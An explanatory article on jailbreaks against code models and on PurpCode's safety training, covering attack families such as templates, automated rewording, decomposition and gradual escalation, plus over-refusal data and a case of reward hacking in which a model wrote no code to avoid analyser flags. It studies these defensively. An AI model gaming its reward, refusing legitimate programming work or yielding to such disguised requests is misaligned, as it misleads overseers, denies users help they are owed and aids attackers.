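# Single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks in the safety training of code models

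## What a jailbreak is and what safety training of a code model tries to achieve

A code model is a large language model that writes, completes and repairs computer programs. Some code models do little else, but many are general chat models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude, that people use heavily for programming. The same skills can help someone break into a computer or write malicious software, so developers train these models to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is a request worded or staged so that a model gives help it has been trained to refuse. A single-turn jailbreak uses one message, while a multi-turn jailbreak uses several, and the attacker sends each one only after the model has answered the one before.

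Developers also create jailbreaks for training by disguising plain harmful requests, and they reward the model for handling them safely. Published results suggest that this training protects better against single-turn jailbreaks than multi-turn ones, and part of the reason is how models learn to refuse requests.

### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the longest stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. This stage doesn't teach the model to refuse, so a model that has read malicious code can continue malicious code. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. For safety, they add harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate. Many also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model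 writes several replies, people rank them, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the higher-ranked ones more likely. Another AI model can do some of the ranking.

What comes out is a tendency and not a rule. A developer can put separate filters around a model, but inside the model no list of forbidden subjects exists for a request to match. The model has to generalise from the harmful requests in its training data to ones it has never met, and the same training pulls it in other directions too. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, point to the training objective of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on whose method GPT-4 builds. Put loosely, the developer maximises

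reward − β × (distance from the original model) + γ × (fit to ordinary text)

where the reward stands for the predicted human rating and β and γ are weights that the developer chooses. The distance term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it discourages the model from drifting far from where it started. Safety therefore enters the sum as one good among several, and a large enough gain on another term can outweigh it.

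Safety-trained models nearly always refuse a request that openly states a harmful purpose, as they did in 2023. Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful prompts from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic (attacks on a system, with its developer's consent, to find its weaknesses) and sent them unchanged as a control. GPT-4 refused 94% of them and gave a harmful answer to one (3%), while Claude v1.3 refused them all. The researchers then reworked the prompts in 28 ways, and for every prompt at least one reworked version succeeded against each model.

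Newer tests give similar results for plain requests. In *PurpCode* (2025), a public recipe for training a code model on plain and disguised requests, Liu, Diwan and colleagues ran six models on a standard set of 1,000 tasks that ask for help with cyberattacks. All six gave safe replies at least 96.8% of the time, and the researchers called the test saturated, meaning so easy that it no longer separates good models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers a wider range of harms. It reports harmless replies to 94.67% of plain harmful requests without a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), and 99.53% with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product. The lower number partly reflects strict grading. The model scored almost two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, mostly on illegal drugs, where it tended to refuse the explicit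 request and then give related practical details.

How well a model resists a harmful request depends on how the request is disguised. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the open model Qwen3-32B withstood 91.8% of seed prompts, the plain harmful requests from which jailbreaks are made. It withstood only 14.1% against an attack in which a program keeps rewording the request until something works. But it withstood 96.3% of a collection of jailbreaks already in public circulation, slightly more than of the plain requests. Developers have probably trained on these jailbreaks or similar ones, and a familiar disguise can make a request easier to recognize as harmful.

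### Malicious assistance and vulnerable code

A chat model fails when it gives harmful information. A code model can fail this way too, but it can also do damage while helping an innocent user. Liu and colleagues treat the two failures separately throughout their work.

Malicious assistance is code or instructions that help someone carry out a cyberattack. The model should refuse such requests or help only with the harmless parts. Vulnerable code is working code with a security flaw, whether or not anyone asked for the flaw. In this case, the model should usually write the program the user wants without the flaw, rather than refuse.

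A user might ask for a few lines of Python that load a settings file in YAML, a common text format. In the usual library, `yaml.load` can do more than read plain data if the file contains something unexpected, while `yaml.safe_load` reads only plain data. Liu and colleagues use this case to illustrate what they want a model to learn, which is to recall the general weakness (a program that treats unsafe input as safe) and pick the safer function. Another common flaw in their data is a program that opens a file and fails to close it when an error occurs. Asking for code that loads or opens a file is not suspicious, and a model that refused such requests would be no use as an assistant.

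Some users do ask for the security flaw. PurpCode holds that a model should decline a request for a mail-sending script that deliberately leaves out security measures. Many ordinary programming requests fall between that script and the innocent settings file. In these, the user specifies an unsafe method out of habit, and the model does best to supply the safe version.

Detecting the two failures also requires different tools. For vulnerable code, researchers use static code analysers, which examine source code without running it and report patterns that match known flaws. Liu and colleagues rely mainly on Amazon's CodeGuru, with GitHub's CodeQL for some tests. These tools apply the same rules to every program, but the rules have gaps. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has 943 entries. CodeGuru has 131 documented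 detectors for Python, some of which correspond to no entry in the catalogue. When a paper reports that 80% of a model's code was secure, this often means that an analyser flagged nothing in 80% of it.

An analyser is little help in detecting malicious assistance, since malicious code may be technically excellent. The same program that copies a folder to a remote server every night can be a backup tool or a means of theft, depending on whether the folder belongs to the person running it. The request and the reply therefore have to be considered together by a judge, which is a person, program or model that decides whether a response is harmful. Liu and colleagues use a language model with written criteria as the judge, after finding that the one supplied with the standard test often wrongly flagged conceptual explanations that no attacker could act on.

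### One message and several

Purpose is harder to establish still when it does not sit in any one message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write a model's reply at step t of a conversation as

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

M is the model, q_t is the message the user has just sent, and the vertical bar means "given". H_(t-1) is the history of earlier messages and replies, from the pair (q_1, r_1) to the pair (q_(t-1), r_(t-1)). In a single-turn jailbreak, t equals 1 and the history is empty, so the attacker has to put everything into q_1. The evidence of intent may be disguised, but it is all in that message. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the evidence can lie in how the messages relate to each other, with none of them looking alarming when read alone. One way to do this is decomposition, which divides a harmful task into parts that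 each look harmless.

The code a model writes in response to a message can depend heavily on the earlier conversation. In a harmless example, a user asks what to do about duplicates in a folder of holiday photographs, and the model suggests moving the copies to a separate folder or deleting them. The user replies, "Use the second option for the whole folder," and the model writes a script that deletes files. If the user had instead asked how to name the photographs, and the model had suggested naming them by date or by place, the same reply would have led to a script that renames files and deletes nothing.

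No one could tell from that sentence alone which script it would produce. In the first conversation, the user never mentioned deletion but only referred to the model's reply, r_1, which had introduced the idea. The history therefore has to include the model's replies, because a later message can depend on an earlier reply, and an attacker can read each reply before deciding what to send next.

A judge, too, can evaluate either the latest reply alone or the whole conversation. Zhang and colleagues write these evaluations as E(r_t, x) and E(H_t, x), where x is the harmful goal. A judge that sees only the latest reply will miss harm that accumulates over several replies. Anthropic grades whole conversations and measures the share in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. Its reviewers noticed that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, sometimes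 helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation.

### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and tested each by building attacks based on it. Researchers take most of their terms for such failures from this paper.

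Some jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. The attacker can state the harmful request openly and surround it with instructions that make refusing conflict with something else that training rewarded. To test whether this conflict made the attacks succeed, Wei and colleagues kept the form of two attacks but replaced the surrounding instructions with ones that created no conflict. On 32 prompts, GPT-4's harmful answers fell from seven (22%) to two (6%) for one attack and from eight (25%) to none for the other. These counts are small, though both fell.

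Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model acquires abilities for which it has never seen an example of refusal. An attack of this type puts a request in a form, such as a text encoding, that the model can read but that its safety data probably left out. The request still contains all the evidence of intent. When given encoded requests, the more capable GPT-4 was more vulnerable than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could read the encoding. 34% of GPT-4's replies were harmful, compared with 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The smaller model mostly failed to make sense of the requests, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer.

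Wei and colleagues concluded from this that bigger models and more data would not by themselves fix either problem. The conflict between aims is in the training objective, whatever the model's size, and each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover. They also warned about narrow fixes. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack, and it refused a harmless control request written as role play. The model seems to have learned, to some extent, to refuse the role-play format itself.

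The researchers could not inspect the training of the closed models they tested, and described their confirmation of this account as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis, and the causes of failure as poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from mismatched generalisation and adds that safety training is prone to overfitting (learning the particular examples too closely) because its data sets are relatively small. The boundary between the two reasons has also become less clear. Both later papers count an educational pretext as competing objectives, but one could as easily call it mismatched generalisation, on the grounds that the safety data contained too few false pretexts.

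Both reasons apply to code, perhaps more strongly than to general chat. Developers train code models hard to finish tasks and follow detailed specifications, which conflicts with training them to refuse. Legitimate security work makes this conflict worse because defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers. Safety data also cover a narrower range of inputs than code models receive. Programmers supply half-finished files, comments, error logs and data in dozens of formats, and any of these can reveal a request's purpose. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Smoke and Mirrors* that the usual training examples state malicious intent openly in the instruction. A model trained on such examples has had little practice at finding intent elsewhere, such as in an earlier message. Wei and colleagues studied only single reworked prompts and left the effect of longer exchanges as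 an open question.

### Counting successes and refusals

The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of harmful goals, for which the model gives the harmful help. These two shares can differ. The best single attack that Wei and colleagues tried on Claude v1.3 succeeded on 84% of the 32 prompts, but at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each prompt, so the rate counted by goal is 100%. The defence success rate is the share of attacks that fail, which equals 100% minus the attack success rate when both cover the same attacks.

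The rejection rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. It can differ from the defence success rate, because an attack also fails when the model misunderstands the request or answers it with harmless generalities. Some researchers, including Ouyang and colleagues, count every reply short of a refusal as a successful attack. They report a rate of nearly 80% for their method when used to ask seven models to write code from a description. They also measured how often the code was malicious and did what the attacker wanted, which was about 65% of the time. This lower figure is the attack success rate as defined above.

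None of these measures covers harmless requests. Those need a separate measure, over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model over-refuses if the word "kill" leads it to refuse a beginner who asks how to kill a frozen process and only wants to close a program. Such mistakes are common in cybersecurity. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports that the model's wrongful refusals occurred mainly in three subjects, including cybersecurity, although it wrongly refused only 0.23% of the harmless test requests overall.

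Suppose two models each receive 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The first refuses all 200. The second refuses 90 of the harmful prompts, answers six with harmless generalities, and gives real help with four. It also wrongly refuses two of the harmless prompts.

| Measure | Refuses everything | Decides case by case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 4% |
| Defence success rate | 100% | 96% |
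| Rejection rate | 100% | 90% |
| Over-refusal | 100% | 2% |

On the first three rows the useless model has a perfect score. Only the last row exposes it.

Something close to this has happened. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with SafeCoder, an earlier method for teaching models to write secure code, and compared it with the original model. On one security test, the share of secure replies rose from 39.6% to 97.9%, and the retrained model replied safely to 99.5% of openly malicious requests. But it answered only 26.3% of a set of harmless requests that sounded like cyberattacks, compared with 90.1% for the original. On a general test of over-refusal, the share answered fell from 90.6% to 15.1%. Its success rate on ordinary programming problems dropped from 79.9% to 48.8%. Its score also fell from 48% to 20% on a test that requires code to be both secure and working,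 which would have been enough to reveal the problem.

Liu and colleagues built XSCode, a test for over-refusal in programming, from 589 short, harmless requests that contain security vocabulary. Six graduate students selected the requests by hand from more than 3,000 candidates. A model gets credit for a request only if it answers and the analyser finds no flaw in the code.

Deployed models show the same tension on a smaller scale. Anthropic tests its models inside Claude Code, a tool that lets the model read files and run commands on a programmer's computer, with 61 malicious requests and 61 harmless or dual-use ones (dual-use tasks, such as checking a website for weaknesses, can serve both defenders and attackers). Without the extra safeguards of the released product, Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.7% of the others. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more,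 90.7%, and helped less, 96.9%. Anthropic had also noted that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that this model helped the most with legitimate security tasks of any model in the comparison and refused the fewest malicious requests. Claude Mythos 5 matched Sonnet 5's 90.7% refusal rate and still helped with 99% of the legitimate requests, so a better model can refuse more malicious requests with less loss of legitimate help. Even the best of these refusal rates leaves about one in eleven openly malicious requests unrefused, a worse record than Anthropic's models have in ordinary chat.

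Over-refusal also depends on the system around the model. Anthropic measured an over-refusal rate of 0.01% for Claude Fable 5 on harmless requests about sensitive subjects, with no system prompt and none of the product's added safeguards. Vals AI, an outside testing company, used the released product with its safeguards on and saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

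## PurpCode's training data: plain requests turned into single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks

Commercial developers rarely publish the harmful prompts they train their models on. The PurpCode team, Liu and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published its recipe in July 2025 and described its prompts source by source. The team also won the Amazon Nova AI Challenge as a defender, according to the ACTION Institute, a research group that includes two team members. The 2025 contest pitted attackers against defenders of code models. The PurpCode project page provides the data, models and code. The team says it reviewed any red-team data it released and removed unsafe or high-risk material, so the public files may be somewhat less harmful than the training set.

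The collection starts from about 93,000 seed prompts. Some 69,000 are meant to elicit vulnerable code from a model, and 24,000 are requests for malicious assistance. The team gathered the two groups differently.

### Working backwards from flawed code

For the larger group, Liu and colleagues started with flawed programs and worked backwards to requests that might lead a model to write similar code. Because they knew which flaw each prompt was based on, they could later give the model a hint about that flaw instead of a full list of flaws.

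The PurpCode team collected 91,974 pieces of code and kept the 7,288 (7.9%) in which the analyser CodeGuru confirmed a flaw. The share with confirmed flaws varied a lot by source. About 8,000 pieces came from Open Source Vulnerabilities, a public database that links each flaw to the change that repaired it, and the team took the version from just before the repair. CodeGuru confirmed flaws in 24% of these, and the confirmed pieces alone covered 81 of the 90 types of weakness in the final set.

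Existing research data sets supplied far more code, almost 65,000 pieces, but only 4.4% of it passed. Most of the pieces were originally in other languages, such as C and C++, and the team used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to translate them into Python. CodeGuru found a flaw in only 3% of the translations, probably in part because many classic C flaws come from managing memory by hand, which Python programmers don't have to do.

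The third source was code written to fill gaps in the public data. Some of CodeGuru's rules concern mistakes in using Amazon's cloud services, and public data contain few examples of these, so the team gave DeepSeek-R1 the documentation for such rules and had it write code that broke them. Out of 19,284 attempts, 2,485 passed the check. These samples added five types of weakness to the set and triggered 16 of the analyser's detectors that no earlier sample had triggered.

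DeepSeek-R1 then turned the confirmed code into prompts, which works out at nine or ten for each piece. The prompts differ in where the risk lies:

- About 26,000 put it in the instruction. Some of these describe only what the program should do, so the model is free to write it well or badly, and others insist on an unsafe method.
- About 21,000 supply the harmless beginning of a program and ask the model to finish it. Nothing the user says is suspicious. A fragment that builds a file path, for instance, invites a continuation that opens the file, and the flaw appears if the model forgets to close it.
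- Another 21,000 or so supply code that is already flawed and ask the model to edit or extend it.

Many of these requests call for a secure program rather than a refusal, so a model trained only on them would get much practice at writing secure code but little at judging a user's intent.

### Requests for malicious assistance

The 24,000 prompts in the smaller group come from data sets that other researchers had published. Some are messages that people typed to language models, taken from sources such as Discord, Reddit and LMSYS, a project that has released a large set of chat logs. Most of those conversations had nothing to do with computer security, so the team used DeepSeek-R1 to pick out the ones that did. Experts or language models wrote the other prompts to test safety training, either for collections devoted to cyberattacks or for the cybercrime sections of more general ones.

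Liu and colleagues wanted both real and synthetic prompts because the two differ in language and subject. Real users state a goal in everyday language and tend to name familiar products, while the synthetic prompts are full of technical terms and unusual scenarios. When the team had Claude 3.5 Haiku sort all the prompts into ten subjects, the real ones clustered heavily around breaking into systems, and the synthetic ones were spread fairly evenly. A model trained only on real prompts might have learned to recognise one kind of crime, and a model trained only on synthetic prompts might have learned to associate harm with jargon.

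The filter was not perfect. One of the real prompts the team prints as an example is about the illegal drug trade and has little to do with programming.

A more serious gap is that few requests in the public data sets are for runnable code. Liu and colleagues note this in their report to the contest, where attackers could be expected to request such code. For the small model they entered, they wrote 1,800 extra single prompts covering 13 kinds of malicious program, and 1,800 extra conversations that used decomposition. They did not use this material to train the 32-billion-parameter model that produced most of their published results. The main PurpCode model therefore learned about malicious assistance largely from requests for explanations and instructions, although it is meant for writing code.

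### Why the team disguised its prompts, and how

Liu and colleagues added jailbreaks because the seed prompts "sometimes reveal malicious intent too plainly", and they wanted prompts that look innocuous but still lead to harm. Their tests support this reasoning, since Qwen3-32B, which had none of this training, already withstood more than nine in ten of the plain malicious requests. A model probably learns little from requests it already refuses. It may even learn to judge requests by alarming words alone, if those words are enough to identify every harmful example it sees.

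The team used three families of jailbreak, all from earlier research.

A template is fixed text that can go around almost any request. The request usually stays in the message, but the template disguises it with a pretext or with instructions that make refusal seem out of place. The team took 22 rules from h4rm3l, a published system for composing jailbreaks, and 235 templates from a collection that other researchers had gathered online.

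Automated search produces wording fitted to one request and one model. This wording hides the phrasing that the model has learned to refuse, but a single message still contains all the evidence of intent.

In gradual escalation, the conversation opens with something innocent and moves towards the harmful goal over several messages. A reader can see where it is heading only by looking at the messages together.

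The counts are as follows.

| Purpose of the prompt | Seed prompts | Single-turn jailbreaks | Multi-turn jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 69,000 | 11,000 | 5,000 |
| Malicious assistance | 24,000 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| Total | 93,000 | 27,000 | 6,500 |

Multi-turn jailbreaks make up about 5% of the whole collection and 19% of the jailbreaks. Nearly a third of the jailbreaks for vulnerable code are multi-turn, compared with under 9% of those for malicious assistance. Arguably, malicious assistance should have the larger share, because that failure depends more on the user's purpose, and a conversation can spread the evidence of that purpose over several turns. The team doesn't explain why the shares differ.

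The jailbreak methods also needed adapting. Their inventors had mostly tried them on short, plain requests, whereas a prompt meant to draw out vulnerable code is long and mixes English with Python. This slowed both the search and the conversations. The team therefore discarded the longest tenth of these prompts, which were 500 to 700 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text), and sampled 1,000 from the rest. The description suggests that all 5,000 conversations about vulnerable code came from that sample. If so, each seed prompt accounts for about five of them, and the set has less variety than its size implies. The set also omits the longest requests, although programmers often paste in whole files.

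### Duplicates, test data and coverage

A data set assembled from many public sources will contain the same prompt several times, and a model trained on it would see some requests far more often than others. To remove near-copies from the malicious requests, Liu and colleagues used min-hash, a standard way to estimate how much two texts overlap. It treats each text as a set of small pieces, for example every run of three consecutive words. For two such sets A and B, the overlap is the Jaccard similarity

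J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of pieces the texts share, divided by the number of different pieces in the two together. Comparing every pair of texts in full would take too long. Min-hash instead puts the pieces of each text in a random order, the same order for all texts, and notes which piece comes first. The chance that two texts have the same first piece equals J. After many random orders, the share of matches is a good estimate of J. The team used 250 orders and a threshold of 0.70, and at that threshold the typical error of the estimate is about 0.03.

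The harmless requests "Write a script that renames my holiday photos by date" and "Write a script that renames my holiday photos by place" each have eight runs of three words, and they share seven. The union contains nine, so J is 7/9, or 0.78, and a filter set at 0.70 would drop one of them even though they ask for different things. The filter would keep a third request, "Can you label last summer's pictures with the day I took them?", which means nearly the same as the first but shares no three-word run with it. Min-hash compares wording, so it removes copies and light edits, but the remaining 24,000 prompts may still contain many versions of the same idea.

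The same limitation applies to the check for overlap between training and test data. A model trained on the test questions would score higher than it should. The team excluded all code belonging to four public security tests, used only the training portions of the data sets it borrowed from, and then compared its vulnerable-code prompts with the test questions using min-hash, which flagged none of the prompts. This is good evidence that no training prompt copies a test question word for word, but weaker evidence that none asks for the same program in different words.

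The two published versions of the work differ on how the multi-turn conversations were produced. The longer-circulated paper names only one method, Foot-in-the-Door. In the contest report, Liu and colleagues also name ActorAttack, and give the same total of 6,500 conversations. They later tested the finished model with ActorAttack. If some of the training conversations came from that method, the attack was not entirely new to the model.

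The set's strongest feature is its coverage. The flawed code behind the prompts spans 90 identifiers in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, compared with 27 for SecCodePLT, the next-best data set in the team's comparison. Of the 90, 65 appear in none of the three other sets. When the team cut its prompts down to a number that the jailbreak methods could handle, it chose the sample to keep as many types of weakness as possible, since a purely random sample would have been mostly the common ones. The most common weaknesses in the flawed code are files left open and unsafe calls to the operating system, as one would expect from everyday Python.

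The 90 weaknesses make up less than a tenth of MITRE's catalogue, though many entries concern hardware or other languages and could not arise in Python. The analyser limited the set more, because the team could keep only code that CodeGuru flagged, which ruled out any flaw that CodeGuru cannot detect. In a comparison on code written by several models, CodeGuru found 11 of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranked as most dangerous in 2024, while CodeQL found four.

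### What a model can learn from these prompts

Liu and colleagues call some of the prompts that supply flawed code pseudo-attacks. These prompts ask the model, for example, to repeat a vulnerable program or fix only part of it. A model that complies does no new harm, because the user already had the flaw, but the analyser still reports the flawed code in the reply. The team neither encouraged nor discouraged such prompts and does not say how many there were.

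Training a model to avoid every flagged line made sense in the contest, where attackers scored when the analyser flagged a reply and some asked models to repeat flawed code. It is more doubtful for an assistant in ordinary use. A teacher might paste in a program with a deliberate mistake and ask for comments that explain each line to a class. A model trained this way would have to correct the mistake or decline, and the teacher wanted neither. This consequence is inferred from how the prompts work. The team's tests of over-refusal did not show a general problem, but they did not cover this situation.

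A model may also learn to avoid what the analyser flags without learning much about security. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoK*, a review of methods for getting models to write secure code. They ran programs written by the 14-billion-parameter version of PurpCode and then tried to exploit them. On CWEval, a set of 119 short tasks in five languages, 30.3% of PurpCode's programs both worked and resisted the attack, compared with 41.2% for the model it started from, a difference of about 13 tasks. On BaxBench, where the tasks are to write complete web applications, PurpCode scored 4.6% and the starting model 3.8%. The review's text describes this as a second loss, but its numbers show a gain of about three tasks in 392.

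The CWEval result looks worse for PurpCode's programming than for its security. The share of its programs that worked fell from 68.9% to 51.3%, while the share of working programs that were secure hardly changed, from 59.8% to 59.0%. So thousands of analyser-approved examples had not made working code noticeably safer on this test. But Patir and colleagues took only one sample per task, and PurpCode had no training prompts for most of the five languages. The test also cannot separate the effect of the prompts from that of the training method.

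It is also unclear how much the size of the training set contributes. *SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) took a tenth of a large collection of ordinary programming exercises and used a model to pick out the 1,327 where a security flaw could plausibly arise, covering 78 types of weakness. DeepSeek-R1 solved each one while reasoning explicitly about what could go wrong, and other models were trained on the results. The share of working, secure programs that QwQ-32B wrote on CWEval rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. PurpCode, with some 78,000 code-security prompts in its main training stage, reached 30.9%.

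These two scores cannot be compared directly, because QwQ-32B had already been trained to reason at length before Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it started well above the level that PurpCode reached. The 14-point gain is more informative. It came from fewer than 1,400 examples, without searching for flawed code or using prompts designed to elicit it. Models trained on one family of weaknesses also improved on another that the researchers had held back, so a long list of weakness types may matter less than the PurpCode team assumed. But the exercises dealt only with vulnerable code and contained no malicious requests or jailbreaks, so a model can't learn from them when to refuse.

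The main doubt about the refusal training is how well it generalises. Liu and colleagues made every jailbreak with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, as the target. The templates would be much the same for any target, but search continues until it finds wording that works on the target, so its results partly reflect the weak points of Llama-3.3-70B. Another model may share some of these and will have others of its own. Liu and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1 in almost every other step, including translating code, writing the vulnerable-code prompts and filtering the real conversations. A model trained on this material may learn to recognise DeepSeek-R1's style, though nobody has tested this.

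Reusing stored attack messages causes the most trouble in multi-turn conversations. The attacker wrote each message in response to Llama-3.3-70B's last reply. A model in training would have replied differently, so a message about "the second option" might refer to something it never offered. Keeping the original replies in the transcript avoids this mismatch, but the model then trains on another model's conversation and never sees how an attacker would respond to its own answers. A live attacker would solve this but require much more compute. The PurpCode team avoided the problem more simply by using only single-turn prompts in reinforcement learning, which made up the larger part of the training.

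## PurpCode's training: rules, rewards and a weaker result on conversations

Liu and colleagues trained their main model, PurpCode-32B, in two stages, starting from the open model Qwen2.5-32B. In the first stage, rule learning, the model imitated worked examples of reasoning about safety. In the second, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own answers and earned a reward for good ones. The second stage used more than four times as many prompts as the first.

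| Kind of prompt | Rule learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code | 12,000 | 78,000 |
| Malicious assistance | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Ordinary programming | 8,000 | 46,000 |
| Basic security questions | 4,000 | 11,000 |

The programming exercises and security questions are there to keep the model useful. Requests for malicious assistance make up a quarter of the first stage but, surprisingly, under 6% of the second. The team had about 40,000 such single-turn prompts, plain and disguised, and reports using all its single-turn prompts in reinforcement learning except some that had proved easy in rule learning. But in their contest report, Liu and colleagues write that this step used all the data except the malicious-assistance prompts, so they may have left most of them out on purpose.

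### Rule learning

The plan follows deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI developed for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces some failures of earlier safety training to two causes. Models had to answer without time to think through borderline cases. They also had to work out the rules from labelled examples, because developers used the written rules only to produce the labels and never showed the models the rules themselves.

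OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system prompt, adds a request, and has the model reason about the rules and answer. A second model, also given the rules, filters out poor answers. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples. The reasoning in these examples still refers to the rules, so the model has to memorize them. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with a reward model that is also given the rules.

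OpenAI illustrates the result with a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. Its o1 model decodes the text in its reasoning, identifies it as a request for help avoiding the police, and refuses. Wei and colleagues used such encodings as their example of mismatched generalisation. Reasoning can let the model turn the request back into plain language, which its safety training covered. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 and refused fewer harmless requests.

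There are far more rules for code. MITRE's whole catalogue is too long to be useful to a model on every request, so Liu and colleagues' instructions combine a procedure for reasoning, a general list of allowed and disallowed content, and hints about the flaws that the prompt is likely to cause. Each hint explains a weakness and usually shows bad code next to good.

The model first considers the user's intent, including whether a stated educational purpose might be a pretence. It then checks whether the request openly asks for something disallowed and looks for flaws in any code the user supplied. If nothing rules the request out, it plans an answer and reviews each part of the plan for risks. It can help fully, help with only the safe part, or refuse with a one-sentence explanation.

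The model writes eight answers to each prompt under these instructions. The team keeps one that passes its checks and drops the prompt if all eight fail. The saved example contains the prompt, the reasoning and answer, and a short system prompt with the general list, but not the hints. So when the model later trains on a request to load a YAML file, it has to recall by itself that `yaml.safe_load` is the safer function.

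Qwen2.5-32B generated its own training examples, so any gains came from the hints and the selection of examples, not from a stronger teacher model. The team's 8-billion-parameter contest model was too weak to do this, so DeepSeek-R1 generated its examples.

### The checkers

Liu and colleagues use the same set of checkers to select examples for rule learning, set rewards in reinforcement learning and score many of the final tests.

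CodeGuru reports security flaws of medium severity or higher. To detect malicious assistance, a language model judges whether the replies in a conversation contain malicious code and whether they explain in usable detail how to carry out an attack. General security education passes, but a harmful reply fails even if it warns the user to use the material responsibly. The team used Qwen2.5-32B as the judge in training because it was cheaper to run. They used Llama-3.3-70B in the tests, which matters because a model can learn to exploit the errors of the judge used in its training.

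Other checkers test whether the model stays useful. For ordinary programming problems, a program runs the code against test cases. For basic security questions, a judge classifies the last reply as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate. Anything but "appropriate" counts as over-refusal, so evasive answers fail as well as outright refusals. A final check requires the reply to give its safety analysis before its answer and not to repeat a string of 32 or more characters eight or more times.

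### Why a refusal earns 0.8

The basic reward is 1 for an answer that passes every check and 0 for one that fails any. In the secure-coding tasks, CodeGuru finds no flaws in a reply that contains no code, so the model learned to get the full reward by writing none. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the developer wanted.

Liu and colleagues therefore used three reward levels for these tasks: 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. They gave refusals partial reward because some coding requests are malicious and should be refused, and because a refusal does less harm than vulnerable code.

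A reward of 0.8 for refusing is still high. If a model writes secure code for a prompt with probability p, its average reward is p for trying and 0.8 for refusing. The reward therefore favours refusal on hard prompts, where the model would succeed less than 80% of the time. The 46,000 ordinary programming problems discourage refusal, since a refusal there passes no test cases and gets no reward.

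The scale would also oddly favor secure code over a refusal when a user asks for deliberately insecure code. The team wants the model to refuse to write the mail-sending script without security measures, but refusing would earn 0.8 under the secure-coding reward, while ignoring the instruction and writing a secure script would earn 1.

### From rewards to training

To learn from these rewards, PurpCode uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) for a model that solves mathematical problems. An older and widely used method trains a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO saves that expense. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the average reward of the group becomes the standard for each answer. For n answers with rewards r_1 to r_n, the advantage of answer i is

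A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_n)) / std(r_1, …, r_n)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose the model answers a secure-coding prompt four times. One answer contains secure code, one is a refusal, and two contain vulnerable code, so the rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0.

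- The mean is 1.8 / 4 = 0.45.
- The differences from the mean are 0.55, 0.35, −0.45 and −0.45.
- The standard deviation is √((0.3025 + 0.1225 + 0.2025 + 0.2025) / 4) = √0.2075, or about 0.456.
- The advantages are about 1.21, 0.77, −0.99 and −0.99.

(Some programs divide by 3 instead of 4 under the root. All four advantages then shrink by about 13%, and their signs stay the same.)

The refusal has a positive advantage here, so training makes refusal more likely on this prompt. If the other three answers had all contained secure code, the same reward of 0.8 would have given the refusal a negative advantage. The rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.087, so each secure answer would have an advantage of 0.58 and the refusal −1.73. The model therefore learns to refuse more on prompts where it usually writes flawed code and less where it usually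 writes secure code, which is roughly what a developer would want.

In the second group, the division also greatly magnifies a small difference. The refusal fell short by only 0.2, yet its advantage is the largest in absolute size of any answer in either group. The less the rewards in a group vary, the larger the advantages become, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as one of the method's biases.

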